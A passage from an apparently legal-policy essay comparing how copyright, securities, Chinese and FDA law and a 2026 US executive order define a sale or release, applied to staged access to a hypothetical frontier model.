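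Patent law has an exception for experiments, much as California's law exempts access for developing or evaluating a model. An inventor who lets someone use an invention mainly to find out whether it works has not put it on sale. Minton tried to rely on this exception but raised it too late for the courts to consider.

### Copyright: a perpetual licence as a sale

Under European copyright law, a software company that sells a copy of a program in the Union can no longer stop the buyer from reselling that copy. The rule prevents a company that has already been paid for a copy from also controlling its resale. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), Oracle's customers downloaded a database program and paid a single fee for a non-exclusive, non-transferable right to use it for an unlimited period. UsedSoft, a German company, bought licences that customers no longer needed and resold them. Oracle argued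 that the rule did not apply because it had not sold any copies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with UsedSoft on this point. It defined a sale as an agreement that transfers ownership of a tangible or intangible item for payment. It treated the download and the licence as inseparable, because a copy is useless without the right to use it. A permanent right to use a copy, granted for a fee that reflects the copy's economic value, therefore amounted to ownership. Otherwise, the court observed, a supplier could escape the rule simply by calling the contract a licence.

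The court also held that the first buyer of an Oracle program must make its own copy unusable when it resells the program, and can't split up a licence for a group of users to sell the part it doesn't need. The court's reasoning doesn't cover customers who have a time-limited subscription or who only use a program on the supplier's computers.

American law can lead to the opposite result on similar facts. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), Timothy Vernor sold second-hand packages of design software on eBay. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the original customers were only licensees, because the contract was labelled a licence, significantly restricted transfers and imposed notable restrictions on use. They therefore had no right to resell their copies, and neither did Vernor. With a strict enough contract, Autodesk could keep ownership of copies that its customers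 held permanently, which is close to what the European court refused to let Oracle do.

For Model M, the difference matters most at step (f). If the bank had a permanent copy in Germany and the weights counted as a computer program, the bank might be able to resell the copy despite a clause forbidding this. Few developers of a powerful model would want that, and they can avoid it by licensing the copy for a fixed term. The problem doesn't arise with API customers, because they have no copy to resell.

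### Exclusivity, duration, possession and control

*Exclusivity* is a poor test for an AI safety rule, although it is decisive for drug patents and helps to show in tax law whether an owner has given up all substantial rights. Merger regulators care about exclusivity because it removes a competitor, but a model that can help with cyberattacks becomes more dangerous as more people gain access. A release rule limited to exclusive licences would cover a private deal with one bank but not a public API with millions of users.

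*Duration* separates a sale from a lease in tax law and was central to *UsedSoft*, but it is of limited use for models. An attacker may need API access for only an afternoon, so a three-month preview is not much safer than a permanent subscription. The length of a licence to the weights matters even less if the customer can secretly keep the copy when the licence ends. A short term might still help show that access is for testing, which matters under California's exception.

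*Possession of a copy* applies better to AI models, because a developer that has handed over the weights can't be sure of getting them back. The two tax regulations draw nearly the same line between the bank at step (f) and the API customer at step (d) that export officials drew for years in their opinions on cloud computing. Possession is a good basis for extra duties on releases of weights, but as the only trigger it would leave out the main way people use frontier models. Even patent law does not require it when an inventor performs a process for payment. The Inflection and Groq deals show another gap, since a company can acquire much of what it needs to build a model by hiring the people who built an earlier one.

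*Control kept by the owner* needs the most adjustment. In *Vernor*, the contract gave Autodesk enough legal control to make the customer a licensee, but Autodesk had no access to customers' computers to enforce it. A developer that has licensed out its weights is in much the same position, unlike one that offers only an API. A release rule that gives credit for control should therefore consider what the developer can technically do. At step (e), for example, a clause letting the developer suspend the cloud company's customers should count for much more if the developer can suspend them from its own computers than if it has to ask the cloud company to do it.

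## Securities law: the audience decides whether disclosure is due

The tests in merger, tax, patent and copyright law mostly depend on what the customer receives, but under American securities law it matters more who the customer is. A company must publish detailed information about itself before it sells shares to the general public, but it can sell the same shares to a few well-informed investors without publishing anything.

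A similar rule for AI would let the developer of Model M run its preview for twelve companies at step (c) without a public report, but would require one before the API opens to everyone at step (d). The argument for this is that disclosure takes time and helps competitors, so the law should require it only for people who can't get the facts themselves.

### A broad definition of "sale"

The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed in response to the stock market crash of 1929, covers shares, bonds and many other investments. Under section 2(a)(3), a "sale" includes every contract to sell or dispose of a security, or of an interest in one, "for value". An "offer" includes every attempt to do so and every solicitation of an offer to buy.

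A temporary transfer of a security can count as a sale. In *Rubin v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that pledging shares to a bank as collateral for a loan was a sale, even though the bank would have had to return the shares once the borrower repaid. The phrase "for value" excludes little more than real gifts, such as shares a grandmother gives to her grandson. Under a definition this broad, a paid licence for Model M would very likely be a sale if a model were a security.

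The definition covers nearly every deal, and requiring public disclosure for all of them would be unworkable. The act therefore relies on exemptions, the most important of which depends on the audience.

### The three stages of a public offering

To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, a document for buyers that describes the company's business, finances, managers and risks. Section 5 of the act divides the process into three stages.

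| Stage | Offers | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company files | Prohibited, with some exceptions | Prohibited |
| After filing, before the registration takes effect | Allowed in speech, and in writing mainly through a preliminary prospectus | Prohibited |
| After the registration takes effect | Allowed | Allowed, with a final prospectus |

By statute, a registration takes effect 20 days after filing, but companies normally postpone that date while the SEC's staff comment on the documents. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete. They don't decide whether the shares are a good investment, and it is illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved the shares. The process is thus disclosure with a waiting period, and California's AI law has no such period.

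Securities law also applies earlier in a deal than the AI laws do, because an offer can break the rules even if nobody buys. A Californian developer that only advertises Model M has not deployed the model, because it has not yet made it available to anyone. One of the exceptions in the first stage resembles an AI preview. Since 2019, it has let any company sound out large institutional investors about a public offering before filing.

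### Ralston Purina and its employees

Section 4(a)(2) exempts sales by a company "not involving any public offering", but the act does not define a public offering. The Supreme Court supplied the test in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953).

Ralston Purina, a maker of animal feed and cereals in St. Louis, had about 7,000 employees and encouraged them to own its shares. Between 1947 and 1951, it sold employees nearly $2 million of stock without registering it. Company policy limited the shares to employees who asked about them on their own initiative. The buyers included an electrician, a stenographer, a stock clerk, a veterinarian and a bakeshop foreman, and they lived in more than 50 towns from New Hampshire to California. Some earned less than $3,000 a year. More than 400 employees bought shares in both 1949 and 1950.

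The company conceded that an offer to its entire workforce would be public. It argued that it had made these offers only to "key employees", but it used that term for anyone who was likely to be promoted, who influenced colleagues or whose advice others sought. Two lower courts accepted the argument.

The Supreme Court reversed them. Justice Clark reasoned that the act protects investors by giving them the information they need for an informed decision, so the exemption should cover people who can "fend for themselves" without that protection. An executive might qualify, since his position may give him the same kind of information that a registration statement would contain. The company had not shown that its stenographers and electricians had access to such information, so the Court treated them as members of the public.

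The court also refused to set a number of people above which an offering becomes public, although it allowed the SEC to use one in choosing which offerings to investigate. It put the burden of proof on the company claiming the exemption, and held that the company's motives, however good, were irrelevant.

Later courts had to decide whether a buyer's expertise could make up for a lack of information. In *Doran v. Petroleum Management* (1977), a wealthy petroleum engineer had bought a share in an oil-drilling venture. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his knowledge of the industry was not enough unless he also had the facts about this venture or a way to get them.

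A preview would therefore not be private just because it was limited to twelve companies. Model M's developer would have to show that each company had seen, or could demand, what a public report would contain, such as the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that received only a login and a price list would be in the same position as the stenographer, even if it employed excellent engineers.

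### Private placements today

The *Ralston Purina* test fits the purpose of the law well, but it is hard to apply in advance, because a company can't be sure how a court will judge its investors. The SEC has therefore written rules that a company can follow to be safe. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues summarise the two main ones in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council. Under Rule 506(b), a company may raise unlimited money from "accredited" investors and up to 35 others who are financially sophisticated, but may not advertise. Under Rule 506(c), it may advertise, but may sell only to accredited investors whose status it has verified.

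An individual qualifies as accredited mostly by having money. The usual tests are a net worth above $1 million, not counting the person's home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years. The company has to give specified information to the 35 others, but none to the accredited investors. A rich dentist who knows nothing about a start-up therefore counts as someone who can look after himself, which departs from what the Supreme Court said in 1953. A list of approved AI partners could have the same fault. It would be easy to check, but being on it would prove little about what a company knew or how carefully it would behave.

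Buyers in a private placement receive "restricted" securities, because the placement would achieve little if they could sell to the public the next day. Under Rule 144, an ordinary investor must generally wait six months before reselling them publicly if the company already files regular reports with the SEC, and a year if it doesn't. The company must also take reasonable care that its investors are not buying in order to resell. It typically prints a warning on the certificate or attaches one to the electronic record, and the agent that keeps the shareholder register will refuse to record a transfer that breaks the restriction.

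A company could also try to split a public offering into a series of small private ones. The "integration" rules prevent this by treating related offerings as one. Under the current rule, Rule 152, offerings more than 30 days apart generally count as separate unless they are part of a scheme to evade registration. An AI rule with an exemption for small previews would need something similar. Otherwise, a developer could give Model M to twelve companies in March, twelve more in April and twelve more in May, and claim that each group was a private audience.

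Frontier developers know these rules well from raising money. Jia notes in *The LLM Public Offering* that they have funded their growth almost entirely through venture capital and private placements, without the public disclosure that registration requires.

### Free shares and mergers

The SEC has twice treated deals as sales even though nobody paid cash or nobody individually chose to buy. The first time involved internet companies that gave away "free" shares in the late 1990s to people who registered on a website and handed over personal details. Some people received more shares for recruiting others. The SEC brought its first cases against such giveaways in 1999. It reasoned that the companies had sold the shares, and should have registered them, because they had received something of value in return, including publicity and a list of potential customers.

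By the same reasoning, the free preview at step (c) would be "for value", since the twelve companies provide fault reports in return and perhaps the use of their names in a press release. This result follows more directly under European and Californian law, because neither requires payment.

The second extension concerned mergers. Suppose Company A absorbs Company B and gives B's shareholders new shares in A. Until the early 1970s, the SEC held that A had not sold them anything, because the exchange followed from a company vote and bound even those who had voted against it. The SEC reversed this position in 1972 by adopting Rule 145. Shareholders who vote on such a merger are in substance making a new investment decision, so they need the same information as someone buying A's shares for the first time. An ordinary stock split, which gives everyone more shares in the same company, is not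 a sale under the rule.

The distinction between a merger and a stock split is useful for thinking about a hosted model that changes after launch. New billing software for Model M's API is like a stock split, while a far more capable model under the same name is like shares in a different company. The comparison is imperfect because Rule 145 depends on investors having a choice, whereas an upgrade can make a model more dangerous whether or not customers had any say in it.

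### When a listed company must report a licence

Public companies have a separate duty to report important events to investors on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Two items on the form can apply to an AI licence.

Item 1.01 covers a "material definitive agreement" outside the ordinary course of business. An agreement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A developer that sells API access every day doesn't have to report each new customer, since that is its ordinary business, but the customer may have to report the contract. The SEC's rules on material contracts include a licence to use a patent, trade secret or process if the company's business depends on it "to a material extent". A listed company whose only product runs on Model M would have good reason to report its API contract, even though that contract could be trivial for the developer.

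Item 2.01 covers the completed purchase or disposal of a significant amount of assets, again outside the ordinary course of business. One test of significance is whether the price or book value exceeds 10% of the company's total assets. Suppose Model M's developer is a listed company with $40 billion of assets, and the rival at step (g) pays $5 billion for its licence. The price is 12.5% of the developer's assets, which meets the test, but the developer must still decide whether it has disposed of anything. The form's instructions mention sales, leases and exchanges, but not licences. A permanent and exclusive licence looks like a disposal, much as it can be an acquisition in merger control, but a non-exclusive one leaves the developer with the same model as before.

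Either report is filed after the event and gives the date, the parties and the main terms of the deal. Neither item requires the results of safety tests, and no official examines the model. An investor who reads the form learns that a bank has licensed Model M, but not whether the model can help someone hack the bank's systems.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings on Form 8-K about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all the filings were about business, including model licences and computing contracts under Item 1.01, and they rarely mentioned safety. A small OpenAI model rated the tone of about two-thirds as positive. This is a rough measure, and a positive tone is unsurprising because companies usually sign contracts they think are good for them. But the result is consistent with the form's purpose of giving investors financial information.

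### AI incidents on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want to extend this system to AI risk. They propose a new item on Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on the one the SEC added in 2023 for cybersecurity, and a standing section in annual reports on how a company manages AI.

Strauss and colleagues would require a company to report a change or failure in a model only if it made a real difference to the company's work, customers, finances or compliance with the law. Releasing Model M, whether through an API or as a download, would therefore not require a report by itself. Their examples of incidents include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of a third-party model that a product depends on.

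APIs come up only as something a company may depend on. For instance, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a listed company with a product built on the model might have had to report an incident, but Anthropic would not have had to report releasing it three days earlier.

The paper favours this over what it calls arbitrary technical thresholds, because courts and company boards already understand materiality. But materiality has a serious weakness as a safety rule. It depends on the size of the company, so a $50 million loss could be a crisis for a small software firm and barely noticeable at Microsoft. Harm to outsiders may not be material unless it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or fines.

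The proposal also depends on developers being public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the brief appeared. Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012 for letting companies stay private longer. Before the act, a company had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders of record. The act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and excluded employees who receive shares as pay. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each vehicle instead, and would cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime or 250 shareholders.

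Even a public offering would give outsiders only part of what they want to know, because the facts disclosed about a developer, though valuable, would not amount to a test of its next model. Jia expects the registration statement to reveal the developer's losses, its contracts with cloud and chip suppliers, and its legal liabilities over training data.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the new body to be working before the end of the year.

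In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would set benchmarks and treat any model that reached certain scores as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share these models voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market". The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and could also look for signs of deception. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

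"Release" triggers the framework in the voluntary phase, and deployment in the American market triggers it in the mandatory phase. Hassabis defines neither term and does not mention APIs, but he says the framework could apply to models "whether they are open or closed". The public can reach a closed model only through an API or an application, so the plan would make little sense if opening an API were not a release. The framework therefore almost certainly covers steps (d) and (h) of Model M.

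It is harder to say whether the preview at step (c) is a release. If it is, the standards body must see Model M before the twelve companies do. If only the public launch counts, the companies could be using the model while the body is still testing it. The change of wording between the two phases might also matter. For example, a developer that launched Model M in Canada first would have released it, but would not yet have deployed it in the United States.

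The proposal's "up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a laboratory could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply. Fortune (2026) described the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much heavier commitment. It also wrote that the later, mandatory tests would apply to models a company wanted to "distribute" in the country. Under a transfer test, "distribute" could exclude APIs. A statute would have to settle both the length of the period and whether API access counts as distribution.

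The comparison with FINRA is loose because FINRA supervises the brokers who sell securities and does not test the companies that issue them. Its closest equivalent to a pre-release review is checking, in many public offerings, whether the banks selling the shares are taking too large a fee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who prefers an approach like the Federal Aviation Administration's and wants a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

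### The Treasury-backed plan and what followed

The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it in July. Bloomberg could not establish what kinds of assessment the plan called for, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do.

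The administration has not published a text, so outsiders cannot be sure what would have triggered a review or whether API access would have counted. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly*, described a draft executive order for a public-private organisation that would "supervise the release of AI models". This suggests that a release would have triggered a review, but "release" may be the journalist's word and not the draft's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would decide whether a body of this kind worked, and how to define release is surely one of them.

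The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled by late August. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* attributes the delay to Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, who raised concerns with the president about an industry-funded regulator. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. In September, Bessent told a House committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

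The companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

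*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them. Without government oversight, it would also lack FINRA's power over brokers, who can't ignore FINRA and keep selling to the public.

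On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), they promised internal controls on models during training and deployment, so these commitments apply even before a release. In early December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

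Federal recommendations should follow soon afterwards, as the president's Super Intelligence Force has until about the beginning of February to deliver them. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it adopted the current rule on integrating offerings, so he knows the law on private placements in detail.

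### Whose risk it is

The private-placement exemption works because the person who gives up the protection bears most of the loss. If a wealthy investor puts $500,000 into a start-up without asking for its accounts and the start-up fails, he loses his own money. Some losses spread to others, for instance when the investor is a pension fund, but the risk falls mainly on people who had some part in the decision.

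Someone who uses an AI model can harm people who took no part in the deal. If a dishonest employee at one of the twelve preview companies uses Model M to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, though they never received an offer and could not have asked for information. The test in *Ralston Purina*, whether the buyers can fend for themselves, can therefore give the wrong answer. A skilled criminal group would pass it, but the same skill makes the group dangerous to others.

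The remedies also differ. Buyers of unregistered shares can generally demand their money back within a year, which puts them roughly where they started, but a refund would not undo a cyberattack.

This is a strong objection to copying the exemption exactly, but parts of the exemption could be adapted. The law could keep the condition that a private audience must have access to information, and require the developer to give its evaluation results to the preview companies and, in confidence, to a government agency. The companies would then know what to guard against, and the agency would be looking at the model on behalf of outsiders such as the hospital. The companies would also have to be chosen for their ability to keep the model secure and supervise the staff who use it, rather than their ability to bear a loss. The selection of trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 is the nearest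 current American example of choosing an audience before a public launch.

Limits on resale could carry over too. A preview contract can forbid a company from sharing its account, selling access to others or training a competing model on the outputs. At step (c), the developer can watch for breaches and close the account. At step (f), the bank holds the weights, and there is no registrar to refuse to record an illegal transfer of them. The adapted exemption is therefore reasonable for a small API preview but a poor fit for a private copy, even though one bank is a smaller audience than twelve companies.

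Self-regulation alone would not fill the remaining gap. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

Finance also shows how much an exemption for private audiences can come to cover. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies such as Google and Facebook once had to go public when they became large, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion of venture capital in 2025 while remaining private. Similarly, a developer with an unlimited preview exemption could keep adding large customers for years without ever holding the "public" launch that would require a report. Capping the number of preview companies or the length of the preview would prevent that.

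## Federal pre-release review: selected partners before the public

The American government's plan for powerful AI models treats the private stage as a step towards a public launch, whereas in finance that stage can last for years. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a developer can show a model to the government first, then to a small group of "trusted partners", before everyone else gets it. Taking part is voluntary. The order doesn't define "release", although it counts the government's time with a model back from a release.

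### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns only "covered frontier models". Officials develop classified tests for cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it.

Because the federal tests are secret, section 3(b)(i) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Under California's law, a developer can check its own computing use against the threshold of 10^26 operations. The federal tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

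Under section 3(b)(ii), the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together under section 3(b)(iii), partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The section doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might qualify, since section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

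Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but notes that a workable mandatory system would need the government's benchmark. A Just Security essay argues that the president could not have imposed preclearance without a statute in any case.

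But section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not stop them from using another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later with its export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pushed into a review could not rely on the word "voluntary" to sue.

### Partner access as a release

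Section 3(b)(ii) refers to releasing a model to trusted partners, so on its wording the preview for twelve companies at step (c) of Model M is a release if those companies are trusted partners. This is true even though they only have API access, because the order does not distinguish between hosted access and a copy of the weights. The word "other" suggests that the drafters also considered the government a trusted partner.

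A lawyer could reply that the drafters used "release" loosely, since section 3(b)(iii) calls the same stage "early access". That would change little in practice, because the government's 30 days would still end when the partners get the model, not when the public does.

Many descriptions of the order leave this out. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing previews before release to the public, and De Mooy refers only to access before release. Suppose Model M's preview begins on 1 September and the API opens to everyone on 1 December. Under the order's wording, the government's access could begin on 2 August. If the period were counted back from the public launch instead, access might not begin until 1 November or later, when the twelve companies would already have been using the model for two months.

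*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give a federal standards agency access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The order uses an earlier reference point, when selected partners get access, which makes sense if the government wants to know what a model can do before any outsider has it.

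The wording works less well for a developer that goes straight from internal testing to a public API. Such a developer never releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the 30 days have no date to count back from. Counting back from the first release to any outside customer would be the sensible solution, but the order doesn't provide for this.

The review period was longer in a draft that leaked before the order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says the signed text is almost the same as the draft Trump had declined to sign, but cuts the review from 90 days to 30. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) also gives 90 days for the original proposal. If the 90 days had run up to the same event, the government could have had Model M from 3 June.

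A developer earns nothing from a finished model while it waits, so the change is worth a lot to the industry. But a shorter review gives officials less time to find out what a model can do. The Congressional Research Service lists an overly short review as a possible gap in the order, along with narrow criteria and developers that decline to take part. Like Hassabis's proposal, the order sets no minimum review period.

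### The framework nobody has published

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, which should turn section 3(b) into a procedure. They met the deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

The order did not require this secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The framework was supposed to identify the trusted partners and set the confidentiality and security rules for the government's access.

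On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a few companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told the companies they would not publish the text but would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

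Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports leaked details of the review, in which secure facilities would store the models and keep detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. If "store" means the government receives a copy of the weights, the developer would transfer that copy before releasing the model to anyone else. A rule that treats transfers as releases would need an exception for this, or the review itself would trigger the duty that comes with release.

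The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising Axios's reporting, adds that open-source models are exempt and that the developer's own employees face limits on using a model during the 30 days. These points are less certain because the account is second-hand and calls the whole framework classified, which Axios does not. If the exemption is real, the review does not cover step (h) of Model M, the only release that nobody can reverse. Open-source models are probably exempt because a stage for selected partners is hard to combine with a launch meant to let everyone download the weights.

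In September, more than two dozen organisations on the left and right called for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The pressure continued in October, when two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was still unknown, among other things, which models it covers and how it affects sharing with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). There has been no sign of publication since.

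The president's Super Intelligence Force has not filled the gap. Trump set it up on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its public statements have mostly been about incidents that happen once a model is running. Clayton, its head, came closest to discussing pre-release review in October, when he told an interviewer that the government should be informed at "each step" without holding companies back, according to MeriTalk. On 3 December,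 the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, but the official account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention what counts as a release.

### Glasswing, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Before the framework existed, developers had already begun giving selected customers access to models ahead of the public. The three best-known cases all involved hosted models, so these customers received no weights.

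| Model | First outside users | Time until wider access | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About a dozen named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic did not plan a general launch of this model | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A small group of trusted partners | About two weeks | OpenAI, with government involvement whose extent is disputed |
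| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A limited set of organisations | Days, as OpenAI planned it | OpenAI, on criteria it has not published |

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The company had found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave the model to organisations that maintain software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

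Glasswing is close to step (c) of Model M. It gave named organisations hosted access, and much of the use was free at first. Such a preview is hard to call a mere test, because the partners were looking for faults in their own software, not in the model. California's exception for evaluating a model would therefore probably not have covered them. That question did not have to be decided, because Anthropic published a detailed system card on the day of the announcement.

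OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group. In statements quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company attributed the limit to a government request and described the users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman called it "bad news" that the model was starting in a limited preview. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

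The case also shows the gap in section 3(b)(ii). OpenAI had planned an open launch and added a release to trusted partners only at the government's request. Before that request, there was no partner release date from which to count back 30 days.

OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra differently. It announced on 3 September that the rollout was starting with a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The wait was much shorter than for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI also applied different safeguards to different customers. The public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a smaller group could get fuller capabilities. A rule based only on the public launch date would not cover a later decision to give more customers the less restricted version, even though the model's name and perhaps its weights had not changed. Decisions about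 who gets early access may also matter for only a few months, because OpenAI's models follow one another quickly. It had brought out GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

### Whether the government approved GPT-5.6

The White House denies that it approves releases. Section 3(c) supports the denial as a matter of law, because the order gave nobody the power to stop OpenAI's launch. The framework was also unfinished, so officials could not have been applying it.

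Press accounts describe a more active role. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) states that the federal government vetted the organisations that got GPT-5.6, and PYMNTS called them partners "approved by the administration". OpenAI's own statement supports a weaker claim. Sharing a customer list with officials does not mean that they could reject a customer, although a company trying to please them would probably have removed one if asked.

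There is better evidence that the government influenced the timing. OpenAI and Altman both said that the government had asked for the limited preview, and the broad launch came only after the reported green light. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but few companies would want to risk an export order like the one that had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier.

This is why critics call the system a licence in all but name, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in its *What Should Be Done* (2026). The label fits the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, but one launch and one export order are weak evidence of a settled system. For anyone defining a release, the timing matters more than the label. The order gives the government a role before partners get a model. In June and July, the government also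 influenced the later step from partners to the public, for which section 3 sets no procedure.

### China: services to the public

China also distinguishes between audiences, but its rule has no separate stage for selected partners. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 defines a provider to include anyone who offers generative AI services through an API, so a developer can't avoid the measures merely by selling API access instead of a chatbot.

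Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a lighter procedure for products that only call a model already filed. The operator registers the product with the local office and shows users the underlying model's name and filing number.

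If Model M's developer were Chinese, the twelve companies at step (c) could probably use the model for their own work without a filing, and so could the bank at step (f) if only its staff used its copy. If an insurance company used the API at step (d) to build a chatbot for its policyholders, the developer would need to have filed Model M, but the insurer would only have to register the chatbot. This is a sensible approach for any regime that covers APIs, because it avoids reviewing the same model again for every product built on it.

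The result at step (c) would be different under the European rule, because supplying a single customer is enough to place a model on the market. The rules differ partly because the Chinese authorities want to control what the public reads and hears. Giving twelve companies access poses little risk to that aim, although twelve users can be too many if the concern is cyberattacks.

### The FDA: investigation and commercial distribution

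US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices have a more developed private stage than either the Chinese measures or the executive order. A company needs evidence from patients before it can sell a new heart implant, so federal law lets it supply the implant as an investigational device for a clinical study. The FDA's definition of "commercial distribution", in 21 CFR 807.3, covers devices that a company holds or offers for sale but excludes those supplied under an approved exemption for investigation.

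Whether supplying a device counts as an investigation or as commercial distribution depends on the purpose and conditions of the supply, not the number of users. A study with 2,000 patients can be an investigation, while selling ten implants to one hospital is commercial distribution. Before studying a device with significant risks, the company must apply to the FDA, and it may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. An ethics committee also reviews the study, and patients must give informed consent.

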